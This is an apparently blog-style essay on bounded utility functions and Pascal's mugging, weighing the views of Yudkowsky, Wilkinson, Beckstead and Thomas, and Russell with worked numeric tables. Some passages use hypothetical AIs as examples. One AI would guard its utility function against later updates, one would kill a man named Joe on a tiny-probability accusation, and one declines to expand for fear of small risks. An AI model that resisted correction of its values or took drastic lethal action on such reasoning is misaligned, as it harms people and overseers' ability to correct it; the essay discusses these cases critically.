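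According to *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, anyone who gives in to the mugging can be exploited for free money, but someone with bounded utility can't. This is roughly true when the promises are unsupported. Frauds who offer evidence can take much larger sums, but their average takings are still limited if the agent judges the evidence correctly. The agent pays at most the value of L × 10^-10 lives for a display with a likelihood ratio of L, and a fraud can produce such a display at most once in L attempts. The average loss to frauds is therefore at most 10^-10 of a life per stranger, or half a millionth of a dollar, however impressive the displays are.

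This limit fails if the agent misjudges the evidence, and muggers have an incentive to mislead it. If people learn that some agents pay when they see a burning portal in the sky, they will look for easier ways to fake one. An agent can also overcount the evidence. Seven tricks, each ten times more likely from a Matrix Lord than from a fraud, give a likelihood ratio of 10^7 only if the tricks are independent, and a conjuror who can do one of them can probably do the others. An agent that multiplies the ratios anyway will pay $5 to any competent magician. A lower K would reduce the damage from such mistakes without correcting them.

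### One ceiling for both offers

Even an agent that judges all the evidence correctly has a problem with the size of K. If it is to refuse to pay $5 for the bare offer however large the stakes, its K can be no higher than 10^17 lives. Updating changes the agent's probabilities but not its utility function, so the same K still limits the value it places on the outcome when the promise is well supported.

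In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger asks whether he should rearrange the planets, or let the Muggle examine the program that runs the other universes. Suppose he does all this for the bounded agent, and the likelihood ratio reaches 10^24. The agent now gives his promise a probability of 99.99%. It has to choose between accepting his offer and saving 10^11 people for certain in some other way. With K at 10^10, the comparison is as follows:

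| Option | Share of the maximum utility |
|---|---|
| Save 10^11 lives for certain | 0.99995 |
| A 99.99% chance of saving a googolplex lives | 0.9999 |

The agent takes the certain 10^11. It would do the same if the safe option saved only 93 billion people.

This is the same timidity we saw in the devil's trades, but here we know why the ceiling is low. The agent had to keep K low because it distrusted a stranger who offered no evidence. It now trusts him almost completely, but the same K still limits how much a googolplex lives can matter to it.

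The agent might do better with K at 10^17, the highest value that still lets it refuse $5 for the bare offer. It would then prefer the mugger's promise to 10^11 certain lives at any probability above about one in a million. But the same problem returns if the safe option saves 10^18 people. The higher K also makes the torn sky much more dangerous. At a probability of 10^-8, the offer is now worth 10^-8 × 10^17 = 10^9 lives, so the agent would sacrifice nearly a billion people for a promise it thinks is almost certainly false.

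Stakes this large can arise without a Matrix Lord. Yudkowsky argues that a future of 10^80 centuries of life is no problem for ordinary decision theory, but it is a problem for a bounded agent. If each century counts as a life, an agent with K at 10^17 would prefer a certain 10^18 centuries to a 99.99% chance of 10^80, even after good science had convinced it that the larger future was possible. It would give up all but one part in 10^62 of that future to avoid a risk of one in 10,000.

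Even if the safe option offered 10^79 centuries, many people would think ten times as much was worth a risk of one in 10,000. To agree with them, the agent would need a K above 10^78. The mugger's bare offer would then be worth about 10^58 lives, and he could get the agent to hand over everything it has. No single K lets the agent refuse him and also take such risks for a future it has good reason to believe in.

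The example of the Muggle's colleague and her dark energy equations gives a similar result on a smaller scale. The Muggle estimates that each person alive today has at least a ten-trillionth of the influence over the future. Suppose this means a 10^-13 chance of deciding whether humanity's descendants ever exist. If there could be a googolplex of them, an agent with K at 10^10 values that chance at 10^-13 × 10^10 = 0.001 of a life, or $5. It would value the chance at practically the same amount if there could be only a hundred billion descendants. The agent believes the equations, but they give it almost no reason to act differently.

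*Against Expected Utility* objects that someone who adopts a bound is stuck with it, and will suddenly stop caring about saving lives once they reach it. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* fears a more gradual decline, in which a person who keeps succeeding cares less and less about each new thing and ends up in a torpor he calls "utility death". The sudden stop happens only with a hard cap. With a smooth bound like v, the agent's willingness to take risks for anything more fades near the ceiling.

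One participant in an online discussion imagined an AI with bounded utility that discovers the universe is much larger than anyone had thought. The AI reasons that it already has 99.999% of the utility it could ever achieve, so expanding further or living longer isn't worth a small risk of losing the utility it was counting on. Such an agent will accept at most about a one in 100,000 risk of losing everything, no matter how much it could gain from the larger universe.

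Another participant replied that expanding might make the AI's existing achievements safer. If so, the AI would expand to protect those achievements, not for the sake of the new worlds. The person who proposed the example admitted that intuitions conflict. An AI shouldn't give up the whole known universe for a 0.01% chance of success in a bigger one, but a vast improvement has to be worth some risk.

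An agent near its ceiling can also act drastically on very improbable threats. In another discussion, someone imagined telling the AI that runs a huge civilisation that a man called Joe has a plan to destroy it, which can be stopped only by killing him immediately. Suppose the civilisation has 300 billion people and K is still 10^10. One person more or less then changes the AI's utility by only e^-30, or about 10^-13 of a life, while losing everyone would reduce it by nearly 10^10. The AI will therefore kill Joe if it gives the accusation a probability above about 10^-23, which is a thousandth of the probability of the mugger's bare offer.

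A defender of the bound replied that any way of adding up value will favour sacrificing a few people to protect a large enough civilisation. This is true, and an AI with linear value would also kill Joe if it gave the accusation a probability above one in 300 billion. But the bounded AI would kill him at a probability hundreds of billions of times lower.

### Raising the ceiling after a discovery

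The obvious fix is to raise K when the evidence shows that more is at stake. Suppose the agent changes K from 10^10 to 10^20 once it is 99.99% sure the mugger is honest. Saving 10^11 people for certain is now worth about 10^11, while the mugger's promise is worth about 10^20. The agent therefore reverses its choice and accepts his offer.

Bayes' rule doesn't justify this, because the rule revises probabilities and the agent has revised its utility function. Under the earlier utility function, the new choice is a mistake that lowers expected utility by 0.000055 of the maximum, which is as much as saving 546,000 lives would add for an agent that has saved nobody yet. If the agent, before the revision, thinks there is a 10^-8 chance of ever facing this choice, it will pay up to $27 to make sure K never changes.

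If the agent doesn't prevent the change, it can be led into a loss that brings no benefit. Suppose that if the discovery happens, the agent will own a ticket with a 99.99% chance of saving a googolplex lives. In advance, a broker offers a contract that applies only if the discovery happens. Under the contract, the agent swaps this ticket for one that saves 10^11 people for certain, and pays a fee worth 1,000 lives. K is 10^10 at this point, so the agent signs. The discovery then happens and K rises to 10^20. The broker offers to reverse the swap for another fee worth 1,000 lives, and the agent accepts. It now has its original ticket but has paid fees worth 2,000 lives. If the discovery hadn't happened, it would have neither paid nor gained anything.

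A more careful agent would foresee that it would reverse the exchange, and wouldn't sign. That saves the fees, but the agent still expects its later self to choose badly and would pay to prevent this. An AI that could edit its own code would have a reason to protect its old K from anyone who wanted to update it, including itself after the discovery.

The agent could avoid the conflict by building in the higher ceiling from the start, with K set at 10^20 in worlds where someone really can save a googolplex people and at 10^10 in all others. Its utility function would never change, so the broker could make no money from it. But it would have to value the bare offer using K = 10^20, because that is the ceiling that applies if the offer is genuine. The offer would be worth 10^-20 × 10^20 = 1 life, and the agent would pay the mugger up to $5,000 without seeing any evidence. The limit of 10^17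 applies to what a googolplex lives would be worth if the promise were true, so a coherent agent can't keep K within that limit while it is sceptical and exceed it once it is convinced.

Raising K also makes the agent more vulnerable afterwards. With K at 10^20, any stranger whose unsupported promise has a probability of 10^-20 can take up to $5,000 from the agent. If the agent had raised K as soon as the sky opened, when the probability was still 10^-8, it would have valued the mugger's offer at 10^12 lives and been willing to sacrifice everyone on Earth. If K rises without limit as the agent hears of ever larger worlds, its utility is unbounded, and the problems with learning can return.

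### The bound compared with the leverage penalty

A bounded agent responds to the torn sky much as an agent with the leverage penalty does: both pay more as the evidence gets stronger, and neither pays more because the mugger names a bigger number. They are similar because a bounded agent values an offer to save N lives at p × v(N), which equals N × (p × v(N)/N). For a single offer, it therefore chooses as an agent with linear value would after multiplying its probability by v(N)/N. This factor is close to 1 when N is small and close to K/N when N is far above K, so the bound works like a leverage penalty that takes effect only at around K lives.

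The resemblance ends when the evidence is very strong. The next table shows how much a googolplex lives are worth to three agents. The figures are new calculations from the standing example and don't come from Yudkowsky or Mennen. The "matched penalty" and "full penalty" agents both have linear value, but the first multiplies its prior by v(N)/N and the second by 1/N.

| Likelihood ratio | Bounded agent | Matched penalty | Full penalty |
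|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-10 | 10^-10 | 10^-20 |
| 10^12 | 100 | 100 | 10^-8 |
| 10^20 | 5 × 10^9 | 10^10 | 1 |
| 10^30 | just under 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^10 |
| 10^40 | just under 10^10 | 10^30 | 10^20 |

The bounded agent and the agent with the matched penalty behave alike until the bounded agent's probability nears 1. The offer's worth to the bounded agent then stops growing at 10^10 lives, because the probability can't rise any further. At a likelihood ratio of 10^30, the agent with the matched penalty still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but it values his offer at about 10^20 lives. The full penalty is ten billion times harsher, but an agent that uses it also values the offer more and more as the evidence strengthens.

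The difference in belief matters most when the agent has an alternative. At a likelihood ratio of 10^24, the bounded agent is 99.99% sure of the googolplex lives and still prefers to save 10^11 people for certain. The agent with the matched penalty values the mugger's offer at 10^14 lives, so it gives up the 10^11 certain lives for a promise it is sure is false. The agent with the full penalty values the offer at only 10,000 lives, so it saves the 10^11. All three have seen evidence that would convince any reasonable person. The bounded agent's error is more tolerable because it understands the situation and can use that knowledge in its other decisions.

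Yudkowsky's unease about paying for a 10^9/3^^^3 chance of doing any good also makes more sense if utility is bounded. If K is 10^10, that chance is worth practically nothing, and the agent would refuse. A bounded agent doesn't need to assign probabilities that small, because it can turn down the bare offer even at a probability of 10^-20.

The forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that, given results like those of Beckstead and Thomas, penalising large stakes in the prior is the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger. The post admits that this doesn't completely eliminate recklessness. Probabilities that shrink as the stakes grow can still favour some long shots, and evidence may later turn up that our actions do have enormous effects. The last rows of the table show how serious this second problem can be. A bound stops the offer's worth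 from growing without limit, but it leads to the timidity described above.

A bound and a penalty match for only one offer at a time. If an agent with linear value is sure it can save two groups of 10^11 people, it values the second rescue as much as the first. For the bounded agent with K at 10^10, the second rescue adds less than 0.005% of the maximum value, because v applies to the total number saved.

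### Whether the ceiling should follow the evidence

A defender of the bound can reply that K should not have changed. Evidence should change the agent's probabilities, because they represent what the world is like, but K represents how much the agent cares about additional lives, and learning that more lives are possible is no reason to care more about each of them. On this view, an agent that saves 10^11 people for certain and passes up a 99.99% chance of saving a googolplex is getting what it wants, and raising K would only make it serve someone else's values.

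*More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* supports this way of thinking about values. Some of Mennen's critics said that abstract philosophical reasoning should determine our values, whatever our instincts say. Mennen agrees that such reasoning has a large role in resolving contradictions between our instincts. But he warns that if we ignored our instincts completely, we would replace what we actually want with what we think we ought to want, which is dangerous by the standard of what we actually want.

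The reply explains why a coherent agent keeps its K, but it helps against the mugger only if the agent's real K is low enough. In the running example, K had to be below 10^17 because the mugger's story had a probability of 10^-20, and that probability has nothing to do with how much lives matter. Someone who examined their values honestly might find that their K was 10^25, and would then have to pay the mugger.

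People's instincts also support different values of K. Most people would refuse the bare offer at any stakes, which suggests a low ceiling. Many of them would probably also be appalled if someone passed up a nearly certain chance to save a googolplex lives in order to save a hundred billion, which suggests a much higher one. Anyone who has both reactions and accepts the probabilities in the example has to override one reaction or give up the idea that a single bounded utility function captures what they want.

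The defender could instead say that people don't know their own K exactly, and that a discovery might help them find it. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* suggests that we often don't need to know the bound in advance. If we add value a little at a time, we can notice that each addition matters less than the one before. We need to know the bound beforehand only if a single choice might take us all the way to it. The mugger's offer is such a choice, and the commenter thinks one involving AI is not so far-fetched.

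An agent that is unsure of its K can learn about it without being exploited by the broker, because it accounts for each possible value from the start. But suppose it is 99% sure that K is 10^10, thinks there is a 1% chance that K is 10^20, and values the first life saved equally in either case. The bare offer is then worth 10^-20 × 0.01 × 10^20 = 0.01 of a life, and the agent will pay up to $50 for it. It will refuse to pay $5 only if it is more than 99.9% sure that K isn't 10^20.

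## How facts about distant value change a bounded agent's choices

An agent that knows its K exactly also needs to know the starting value of v, which the calculations so far mostly set to zero. If the agent cares about lives wherever and whenever people live them, the bound applies to the total, so the worth of one more life depends on how many good lives there are already. About 10^11 people have lived on Earth so far, ten times the K in the standing example, and nobody knows how many live elsewhere. Value that exists whatever the agent does is called *background value*.

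### The Egyptology objection

The problem first came up in population ethics, as an objection to the view that a population is better the higher its average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child today depends on whether the child would raise or lower the average for everyone who ever lives, and therefore on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. It seems absurd that a couple should have to study ancient Egypt before deciding to have a child. Jeff McMahan made this objection in 1981, though people often credit it to Derek Parfit.

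Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues that anyone who refuses to be reckless faces a version of the same objection. The principle at stake is Background Independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so after we add the same fixed amount of value to every possible outcome of both.

A bounded agent can easily violate this. Take the curve v(x) = x/(x + K), which rises from 0 towards 1 and is halfway up at K lives. The agent can save K lives for certain, or take a 30% chance of saving 10K:

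| Background value | Gain from saving K for certain | Expected gain from a 30% chance of 10K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 100K | 0.00010 | 0.00027 |

With no background value, the agent takes the sure thing. If 100K good lives exist in distant galaxies, it takes the gamble, although its choice and those lives don't causally affect each other.

The agent's preference between the two rescues switches when the background value reaches 2.5K, or 25 billion good lives if K is 10^10. About 100 billion people have lived, so its preference depends on whether the average past life was worth more or less than a quarter of a good one. An agent with this curve would have to find out how well past people, such as the ancient Egyptians, lived before it could choose between two rescues today.

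A little algebra shows what the background is doing. With b lives in the background, the gain from saving n more is proportional to n/(n + K + b). This is the original curve with K + b in place of K, so each distant life the agent learns about raises its effective saturation scale by one. That undermines the protection against the mugger, which required a K no higher than 10^17. With K at 10^10 and the bare offer still at a probability of 10^-20, the offer looks like this:

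| Good lives in the background | Effective saturation scale | The most the bare offer can be worth, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^10 | 10^-10 |
| 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^11 | about 10^-9 |
| 10^17 | 10^17 | 0.001 |
| 10^23 | 10^23 | 1,000 |

The last row uses Bostrom's estimate for our supercluster. If an agent became convinced that this many people already lived there, it would pay the mugger up to $5 million on his word alone, even though it had learned nothing about him.

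### The exponential exception

The standing example's curve, v(n) = K(1 − e^(−n/K)), does not have this problem. If b lives exist in the background, the gain from saving n lives is e^(−b/K) times what it would otherwise be, for any n. The background therefore shrinks the expected gain from every gamble over lives by the same factor, and the agent ranks the gambles in the same order. It prefers saving K lives for certain to a 30% chance of saving 10K, whether the galaxies are empty or full.

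The same is true if the agent is unsure how much background value there is, as long as the amount is independent of how its options turn out. The common factor is then the average of e^(−b/K) over the possible backgrounds. So the earlier results about the mugger's promises and the devil's trades mostly still hold.

Wilkinson says in a footnote that expected utility theory violates Background Independence if the utility function is concave or bounded. That is too broad, since the exponential curve is concave and bounded above but satisfies the principle. Adding b leaves every ranking unchanged only if it multiplies the utility of one more life by the same factor wherever on the curve the agent starts. Among smooth, increasing functions, only straight lines and exponentials have this property.

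The exception also covers only trade-offs between lives. Suppose the agent also cares about its own comfort, separately from the total, and would give up $5,000 worth of comfort to save one life if there were no background value. With 10^11 good lives in the past, saving a life is worth only e^-10 times as much to the agent, so it will give up only 23 cents' worth of comfort. Every addition to the total is now worth less to the agent, while its comfort is worth the same as before. Beckstead and Thomas object to this kind of conclusion, using the example of greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. They say that this improvement could not plausibly be made trivial by a lot of great things having happened in remote galaxies long ago.

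### Threats, floors and unhappy histories

The exponential curve is bounded above but not below. Below zero it falls faster and faster, so each additional miserable life counts for more than the one before. A mugger can exploit this by threatening to create 170 billion lives, each as bad as a good life is good. The agent would value that loss at about 2.4 × 10^17 lives. At a probability of 10^-20, the expected loss is 0.0024 of a life, which is enough to make the agent hand over $5. To get $5 from an agent with linear value, the mugger would have to threaten to create more than 10^17 such lives.

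The mirrored curve described earlier has a floor, which limits such threats. But it is not a single exponential, so the background matters again. Suppose an agent with this curve and K at 10^10 is certain that 200 billion happy people exist elsewhere. Its utility is so close to the ceiling that keeping $5 adds only 2 × 10^-12. A threat of unlimited misery could take its utility from the ceiling to the floor, a loss of 2K. At a probability of 10^-20, the expected loss is 2 × 10^-10, so the agent would pay up to about $485 to avert the threat. The same agent in a universe with no background value would refuse to pay $5.

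A mirrored curve also makes the agent's attitude to risk depend on whether history has been good or bad. Suppose it can save six billion people for certain or take an even chance of saving ten billion:

| Total background value | Gain from the sure six billion, relative to K | Expected gain from the even chance, relative to K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| −10^10 lives | 0.30 | 0.32 |

If the background adds up to zero, the agent saves the six billion. If it is as bad as ten billion good lives are good, the agent gambles, even though the gamble saves a billion fewer people on average. A happier or unhappier history would shrink the numbers in its row without changing their order. The agent therefore needs to know about history to decide whether to gamble with six billion lives.

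So an exponential agent can ignore a fixed background only if it has no floor, and without a floor it is helpless against threats.

### When the background is very uncertain

Wilkinson has a further argument about agents that satisfy Background Independence but refuse to be reckless. His example is the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about than Egypt. As Russell sets it out, enough uncertainty about what happened there can lead the agent to judge a risky option better than a safe one, even though it would not prefer the risky option if it knew the facts, whatever they were. The agent knows beforehand that years of research would reverse its judgement.

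The argument relies on a result about stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Wilkinson gives the conditions in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Suppose the safe option saves s lives for certain, and the risky one saves more than s/p lives with probability p. The risky option dominates if the background has a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical peak whose two tails shrink exponentially) with a scale of at least s/p.

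This is compatible with the claim that an independent background never changes the exponential agent's ranking, because a Laplace background wide enough for Wilkinson's result makes the agent's expected utility minus infinity for every option. Without a floor on utility, the badness of a terrible history grows exponentially. If the scale of the uncertainty is K or more, that badness grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks, so expected utility is minus infinity. An agent that would refuse the risky option at any stakes must have a K no greater than s/p, so any Laplace background wide enough for Wilkinson's result has a scale of at least K.

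A weakness of Wilkinson's argument is that it relies on a principle that reckless agents also violate, as Russell points out. That principle is closely related to the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which Lin violated with her St. Petersburg tickets.

### Decision weight

The discussion so far has assumed that the background is independent of what the options achieve. That assumption fails in the most damaging cases. If an option works only in some possible worlds, the agent has to compare saving a life in a crowded world with saving one in an empty world.

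A world's *decision weight* is its probability times the worth of one more life there. To choose between options that would save modest numbers of lives, the agent multiplies the lives each option would save in each world by that world's decision weight and adds up the results. The weights are the probabilities if value is linear, but if value is bounded, a very improbable world can have nearly all the weight.

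Suppose astronomers pick up what look like broadcasts from a distant civilisation of 200 billion happy people, or 20K. After a careful study, the odds that the civilisation exists are a million to one. The exponential agent's weights are as follows:

| | The civilisation exists | It does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.999999 | 10^-6 |
| Worth of one more life | 2.1 × 10^-9 | 1 |
| Decision weight | 2.1 × 10^-9 | 10^-6 |
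| Share of the total weight | 0.2% | 99.8% |

(The table leaves out the people who have lived on Earth, because they are in both worlds and would shrink both weights equally.)

The agent can fund one of two projects. One develops a medical treatment described in the broadcasts, which will save 10,000 people on Earth if the civilisation is real. The other builds a shield to protect 100 people from a natural source of radiation that must exist if the signals are not broadcasts. The treatment is worth 10,000 × 2.1 × 10^-9, or about 0.00002. The shield is worth 100 × 10^-6, or 0.0001. The agent builds the shield, although it is almost certain that there is no radiation and the treatment would have saved 10,000 people.

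The agent believes in the civilisation as firmly as the evidence supports, and would bet on its existence at long odds if the prize were a good that didn't count towards the total. But by its own standards, most of what it can still achieve is in the world without the civilisation, which it thinks is not the real one. It would choose the treatment only if the odds in favour of the civilisation rose to about five million to one. The two worlds would have equal weight at 485 million to one, which takes about 29 bits of evidence if the agent started at even odds. Every further ten billion people in the civilisation multiply the required odds by 2.7, so for a civilisation of a trillion people the agent would need 144 bits.

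The slower curve, x/(x + K), does better here. At a background of 20K, one more life is worth 1/441 of the original amount, and the near-empty world has only 0.04% of the weight. But if the civilisation had a hundred trillion people, the near-empty world would again have 99% of the weight. No choice of curve removes the effect entirely. If utility keeps rising at an ever slower rate and never passes a ceiling, the worth of one more life approaches zero as the background grows, and some background is large enough for an improbable world to determine the decision.

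These weights also give the mugger another way to exploit even the exponential agent. Suppose he adds that the whole universe is his simulation and the distant civilisation is only scenery. This makes his story ten times less probable, at 10^-21, so the promise of a googolplex lives is worth 10^-11. While the odds in favour of the civilisation are a million to one, keeping $5 is worth 10^-9, mostly because of the possibility that nobody is out there, and the agent refuses. Evidence from better telescopes then raises the odds to a billion to one. The mugger's promise is still unsupported, but keeping $5 is now worth only 3 × 10^-12, so the agent would pay him up to $16.

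### Long shots in utopia

Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case called Lingering Doubt. People live in a utopia, and historians have good records showing that life was just as good in the past. But nobody can rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a horrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are accurate. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. Beckstead and Thomas say a bounded agent might prefer the second policy.

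In the standing example, suppose the good history contains 300 billion good lives and the false one has a total value of zero. Eight billion people are alive, each would gain a hundredth of a life, and the conspiracy theory has a probability of one in a million. The exponential agent scales down the benefit to all eight billion because of the happy past, and values it at 7.5 × 10^-6. Giving 1,000 people the same benefit each, but only if the records are fake, is worth 10^-5 once the agent accounts for that probability, so it helps the 1,000.

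Beckstead and Thomas conclude that bounding utility does less than it seems to stop tiny probabilities from dominating an agent's choices, because all the timid theories they examine recommend some counterintuitive long shots. They do not claim to have shown this for every timid theory. Their claim about distant events, however, covers any timid theory if the goods it is timid about can exist far away without losing value. Such a theory's ranking of options must sometimes depend in extreme ways on parts of the world that the choice doesn't affect.

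To show this, they compare two ways of creating good lives. One creates a trillion times as many lives as the other, with a trillion times the probability, and seems obviously better. With K at 10^10, the following numbers make the exponential agent choose the other one:

| | Probability 1/2 | Probability 5 × 10^-13 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in another galaxy, whatever the agent does | 3 × 10^11 | 0 | 0 |
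| Lives created by the long shot | 0 | 3 × 10^11 | 0 |
| Lives created by the better bet | 3 × 10^23 | 0 | 0 |

The better bet pays off only when the other galaxy is already full of happy people, so the agent values it at about 0.0005 of a life. The long shot pays off only when that galaxy is empty, and the agent values it at 0.005 of a life. The agent therefore takes one chance in two trillion over an even chance of a far larger prize. If neither bet's payoff depended on the other galaxy's population, the exponential agent would take the even chance.

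The argument works just as well if the example is about people who receive a large benefit, as it is in a 2020 version of Beckstead and Thomas's paper. It therefore still applies if someone objects that creating happy people is not valuable in the way that helping existing people is.

It doesn't depend on caring about strangers either. Imagine a very long-lived egoist who values only his own happy years, with K at 1,000 years. He remembers 20,000 happy years, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone implanted the memories and he is actually young. He must choose between 100 more happy years if his memories are real and one more if they are false. He chooses the single year, for the same reason that the altruist built the radiation shield. He could also be exploited, since he would give up most of his fortune for remedies that help only people with false memories.

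### A high enough ceiling

A defender of the bound can reply that all these agents are unrealistically close to their ceilings. With K at 10^17, the 10^11 people who have lived on Earth reduce the worth of one more life by only a millionth, so Egyptology is irrelevant in practice. This answers the original form of the objection well, but it requires a high K, which makes the agent willing to sacrifice nearly a billion lives once the sky tears open.

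It also relies on the universe not already containing too much value. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bostrom's observation that many astrophysicists now think the universe is infinite, which would make it likely to contain infinitely many valuable lives. If only good lives counted, a bounded agent in such a universe would already be at its utility ceiling, and one more life would add nothing. The agent's choices would then depend only on what happens in finite worlds, however improbable those were, and no finite amount of evidence for an infinite universe could change what it does. An agent with linear value that compares totals is no better off, since adding a life to an infinite total leaves it infinite. Both agents would need a way to compare infinite worlds that doesn't rely only on their totals.

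### Counting only what is near

Another reply is to value distant things separately. Russell describes a simple model in which an agent has one bounded function for nearby value and another for distant value, and adds the two. Events in another galaxy then can't affect how the agent ranks options whose effects are all on Earth, even if the agent is uncertain about that galaxy and the uncertainty is correlated with its options.

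The drawback is that value in one place can't always compensate for a loss in another. If K is 10^10 in both regions and the distant one already has 200 billion happy people, adding a trillion more there is worth about as much as saving 21 people in an otherwise empty region here. Russell accepts that this is strange, but says that every consistent view is strange in some way.

It is also hard to say where "near" ends. If the agent counts whatever it can affect as near, the boundary moves as its technology improves, and its utility function changes too. The broker who exploited the agent that raised its K could then take money from this agent as well. If the boundary is fixed, there may still be plenty of value inside it that the agent's choice doesn't affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that distance only makes their argument vivid. It is odd for a choice to depend so heavily on people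 it doesn't affect, even if they live next door.

Restricting the sum to one's own life or good deeds doesn't remove the background either. The egoist above counted only his own years. An immortal who counted only the people he had rescued would value each new rescue less than the last. If he lost his records, he would have to investigate his past before deciding how much to sacrifice for the next rescue. Two such rescuers might also compete to save the same person, since each would count only his own successes.

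### Judging by proportional change

Another possible repair uses the exponential curve, on which saving n lives always closes the same proportion of the gap between the current total and the ceiling, however small the gap. An altruist near the ceiling can therefore say that a tiny improvement is still the best one available, and that the resources it would use have lost value at the same rate. This correctly describes the exponential agent's choices when the background is fixed and everything at stake is in the sum.

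To deal with the broadcasts, however, the agent would have to measure the proportion separately in each possible world before multiplying by the probabilities. The treatment would then close a millionth of the gap in the likely world, the shield would close a hundred-millionth in the unlikely one, and the agent would sensibly choose the treatment. But it would then be valuing only the difference it makes, which is a separate theory with its own difficulties, and would no longer be maximising the expectation of a bounded function of total value.

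### Accepting the dependence

The remaining reply is that distant value should matter. Someone who thinks that more happy people add little value to a universe that already has 10^12 of them will naturally ask how many there are. On this view, Egyptology is relevant for the same reason that a village's existing food supply is relevant to a charity.

The comparison is fairly weak. Extra food is less useful to a village that has plenty because the same people would eat it, but a person rescued on Earth gets nothing from the happiness of strangers in another galaxy. As Wilkinson notes, we are often clueless about the remote past, so a theory that makes our duties depend on it also gives us little practical guidance.

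Russell offers the defender better support by showing that some dependence on distant events is hard for anyone to avoid. His example uses three lotteries for saving lives. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and separately flips a bonus coin once. The columns show how the bonus coin lands and how many flips the first coin takes:

| Lives saved | Heads, 1 flip | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 flip | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
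|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

W is the St. Petersburg game with lives as prizes. X and Y each have the same probabilities as W, but every prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W is better than either. If distant events never mattered, having W both here and in a distant galaxy would be better than having X here and Y there. But in the last row, X and Y together always save exactly as many people as two copies of W. So if all that matters is how many people are saved, the ranking of lotteries here must sometimes depend on which lottery is running far away.

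Russell concludes that we should be much less confident in our intuitions about distant events, including those Beckstead and Thomas appeal to. Wilkinson replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that we can keep the intuition for events that are probabilistically independent of our choices, as events in ancient Egypt usually are. This narrower principle does not apply to X and Y, because they depend on the same coins, and as far as Wilkinson can tell it is consistent with being reckless.

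That narrower principle would also excuse the exponential agent in the broadcast case, because the civilisation's existence is not independent of what the two projects achieve. But the excuse is weak, because distant events matter to an agent with linear value in Russell's example only when a lottery has infinitely many possible prizes, while they mattered to the bounded agent with just two possible worlds and a choice between saving 100 people and saving 10,000.

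## What can be added to a bound, or put in its place

A bounded agent refuses the offer when there is no evidence for it and pays when there is. But it undervalues huge stakes even when it has good reason to believe they are real, and irrelevant facts about distant lives can change its choices. Other proposals try to do better, but none can avoid every drawback. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a 2025 survey of the debate, Kosonen points out that recklessness follows from several sets of plausible principles, so anyone who avoids it must give up at least one principle from each set.

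### Choosing a policy instead of an act

One reply to *Pascal's Muggle* is to choose the agent's policy by the incentives it creates, without changing the agent's values. Robbers carry guns because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint, and they would carry bananas if people also handed over their wallets to robbers holding bananas. Similarly, an agent that pays for an unsupported promise gives liars a reason to make one. Paying only after the sky opens gives them no such reason, because faking that display would cost far more than $5, and anyone who can really tear the sky has easier ways to get the money. The agent should therefore refuse offers made without evidence and pay for those backed by it, even if it thinks the mugger is probably lying in both cases.

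This policy gives sensible answers in both cases, but an agent with linear value has no reason to adopt it. If paying attracted a billion liars who each took $5, the agent would lose a million lives' worth of money, while a single bare offer has an expected gain of 10^(10^100 − 20) lives. A commenter on the reply noted that someone who really valued 3^^^3 lives in proportion to their number would keep paying the liars and, after running out of money, would look desperately for more.

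According to the reply, similar agents on other worlds are making the same decision, including some of the people whose lives are supposedly at stake, so the costs of paying grow with the number of people, as the benefits do. Defenders of the leverage penalty counted consequences in the same way, and with linear value the total does not converge. The policy argument also applies only to creatures that respond to incentives. The agent's prior includes hypotheses on which a googolplex lives depend on whether the agent taps its foot, and in those cases there is no one for a policy to deter.

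The incentive argument is more useful to an agent that already has a bound. Without it, that agent needed a K of 10^17 or less to refuse to pay $5 for an offer made without evidence. Suppose one stranger in a million now makes such promises, and a policy of paying would lead every stranger to make them. Liars would become a million times as common but honest Matrix Lords would not, so the average payment would do a millionth as much good. The agent could then refuse with a K as high as 10^23. But a torn sky is hard to fake, so the argument no longer applies once the agent sees one. At that K, the offer backed by this evidence is worth 10^15 lives, and the agent would sacrifice everyone on Earth for it.

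### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* traces this idea from d'Alembert and Buffon in the eighteenth century to Smith (2014) and Monton (2019). According to Francis, Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and Condorcet put it at 1 in 144,768. Monton lets each person choose the threshold, within reason.

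*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive a threshold from a common justification for maximising expected utility, that the average result of many bets approaches the expected result. Suppose someone offers a 10^-21 chance of 10^100 happy lives. A person who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and there would still be a 99.9999999998% chance that none of them would succeed. The post suggests ignoring events expected to happen less than once in a lifetime.

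Its author admits that this threshold is probably too high, since people who followed it wouldn't wear seat belts. A commenter also describes a lottery in which ten thousand people are offered tickets. Each ticket holder receives $1, except for one chosen at random, who must pay $20,000. If everyone ignores the small chance of having to pay, they all accept and together lose $10,001. The long-run justification is weak too. Tarsney reports a general consensus that long-run arguments fail even for ordinary bets, partly because nobody faces an infinite series of them. The standard defence of expected utility now relies on axioms about preferences, which apply even to a single bet.

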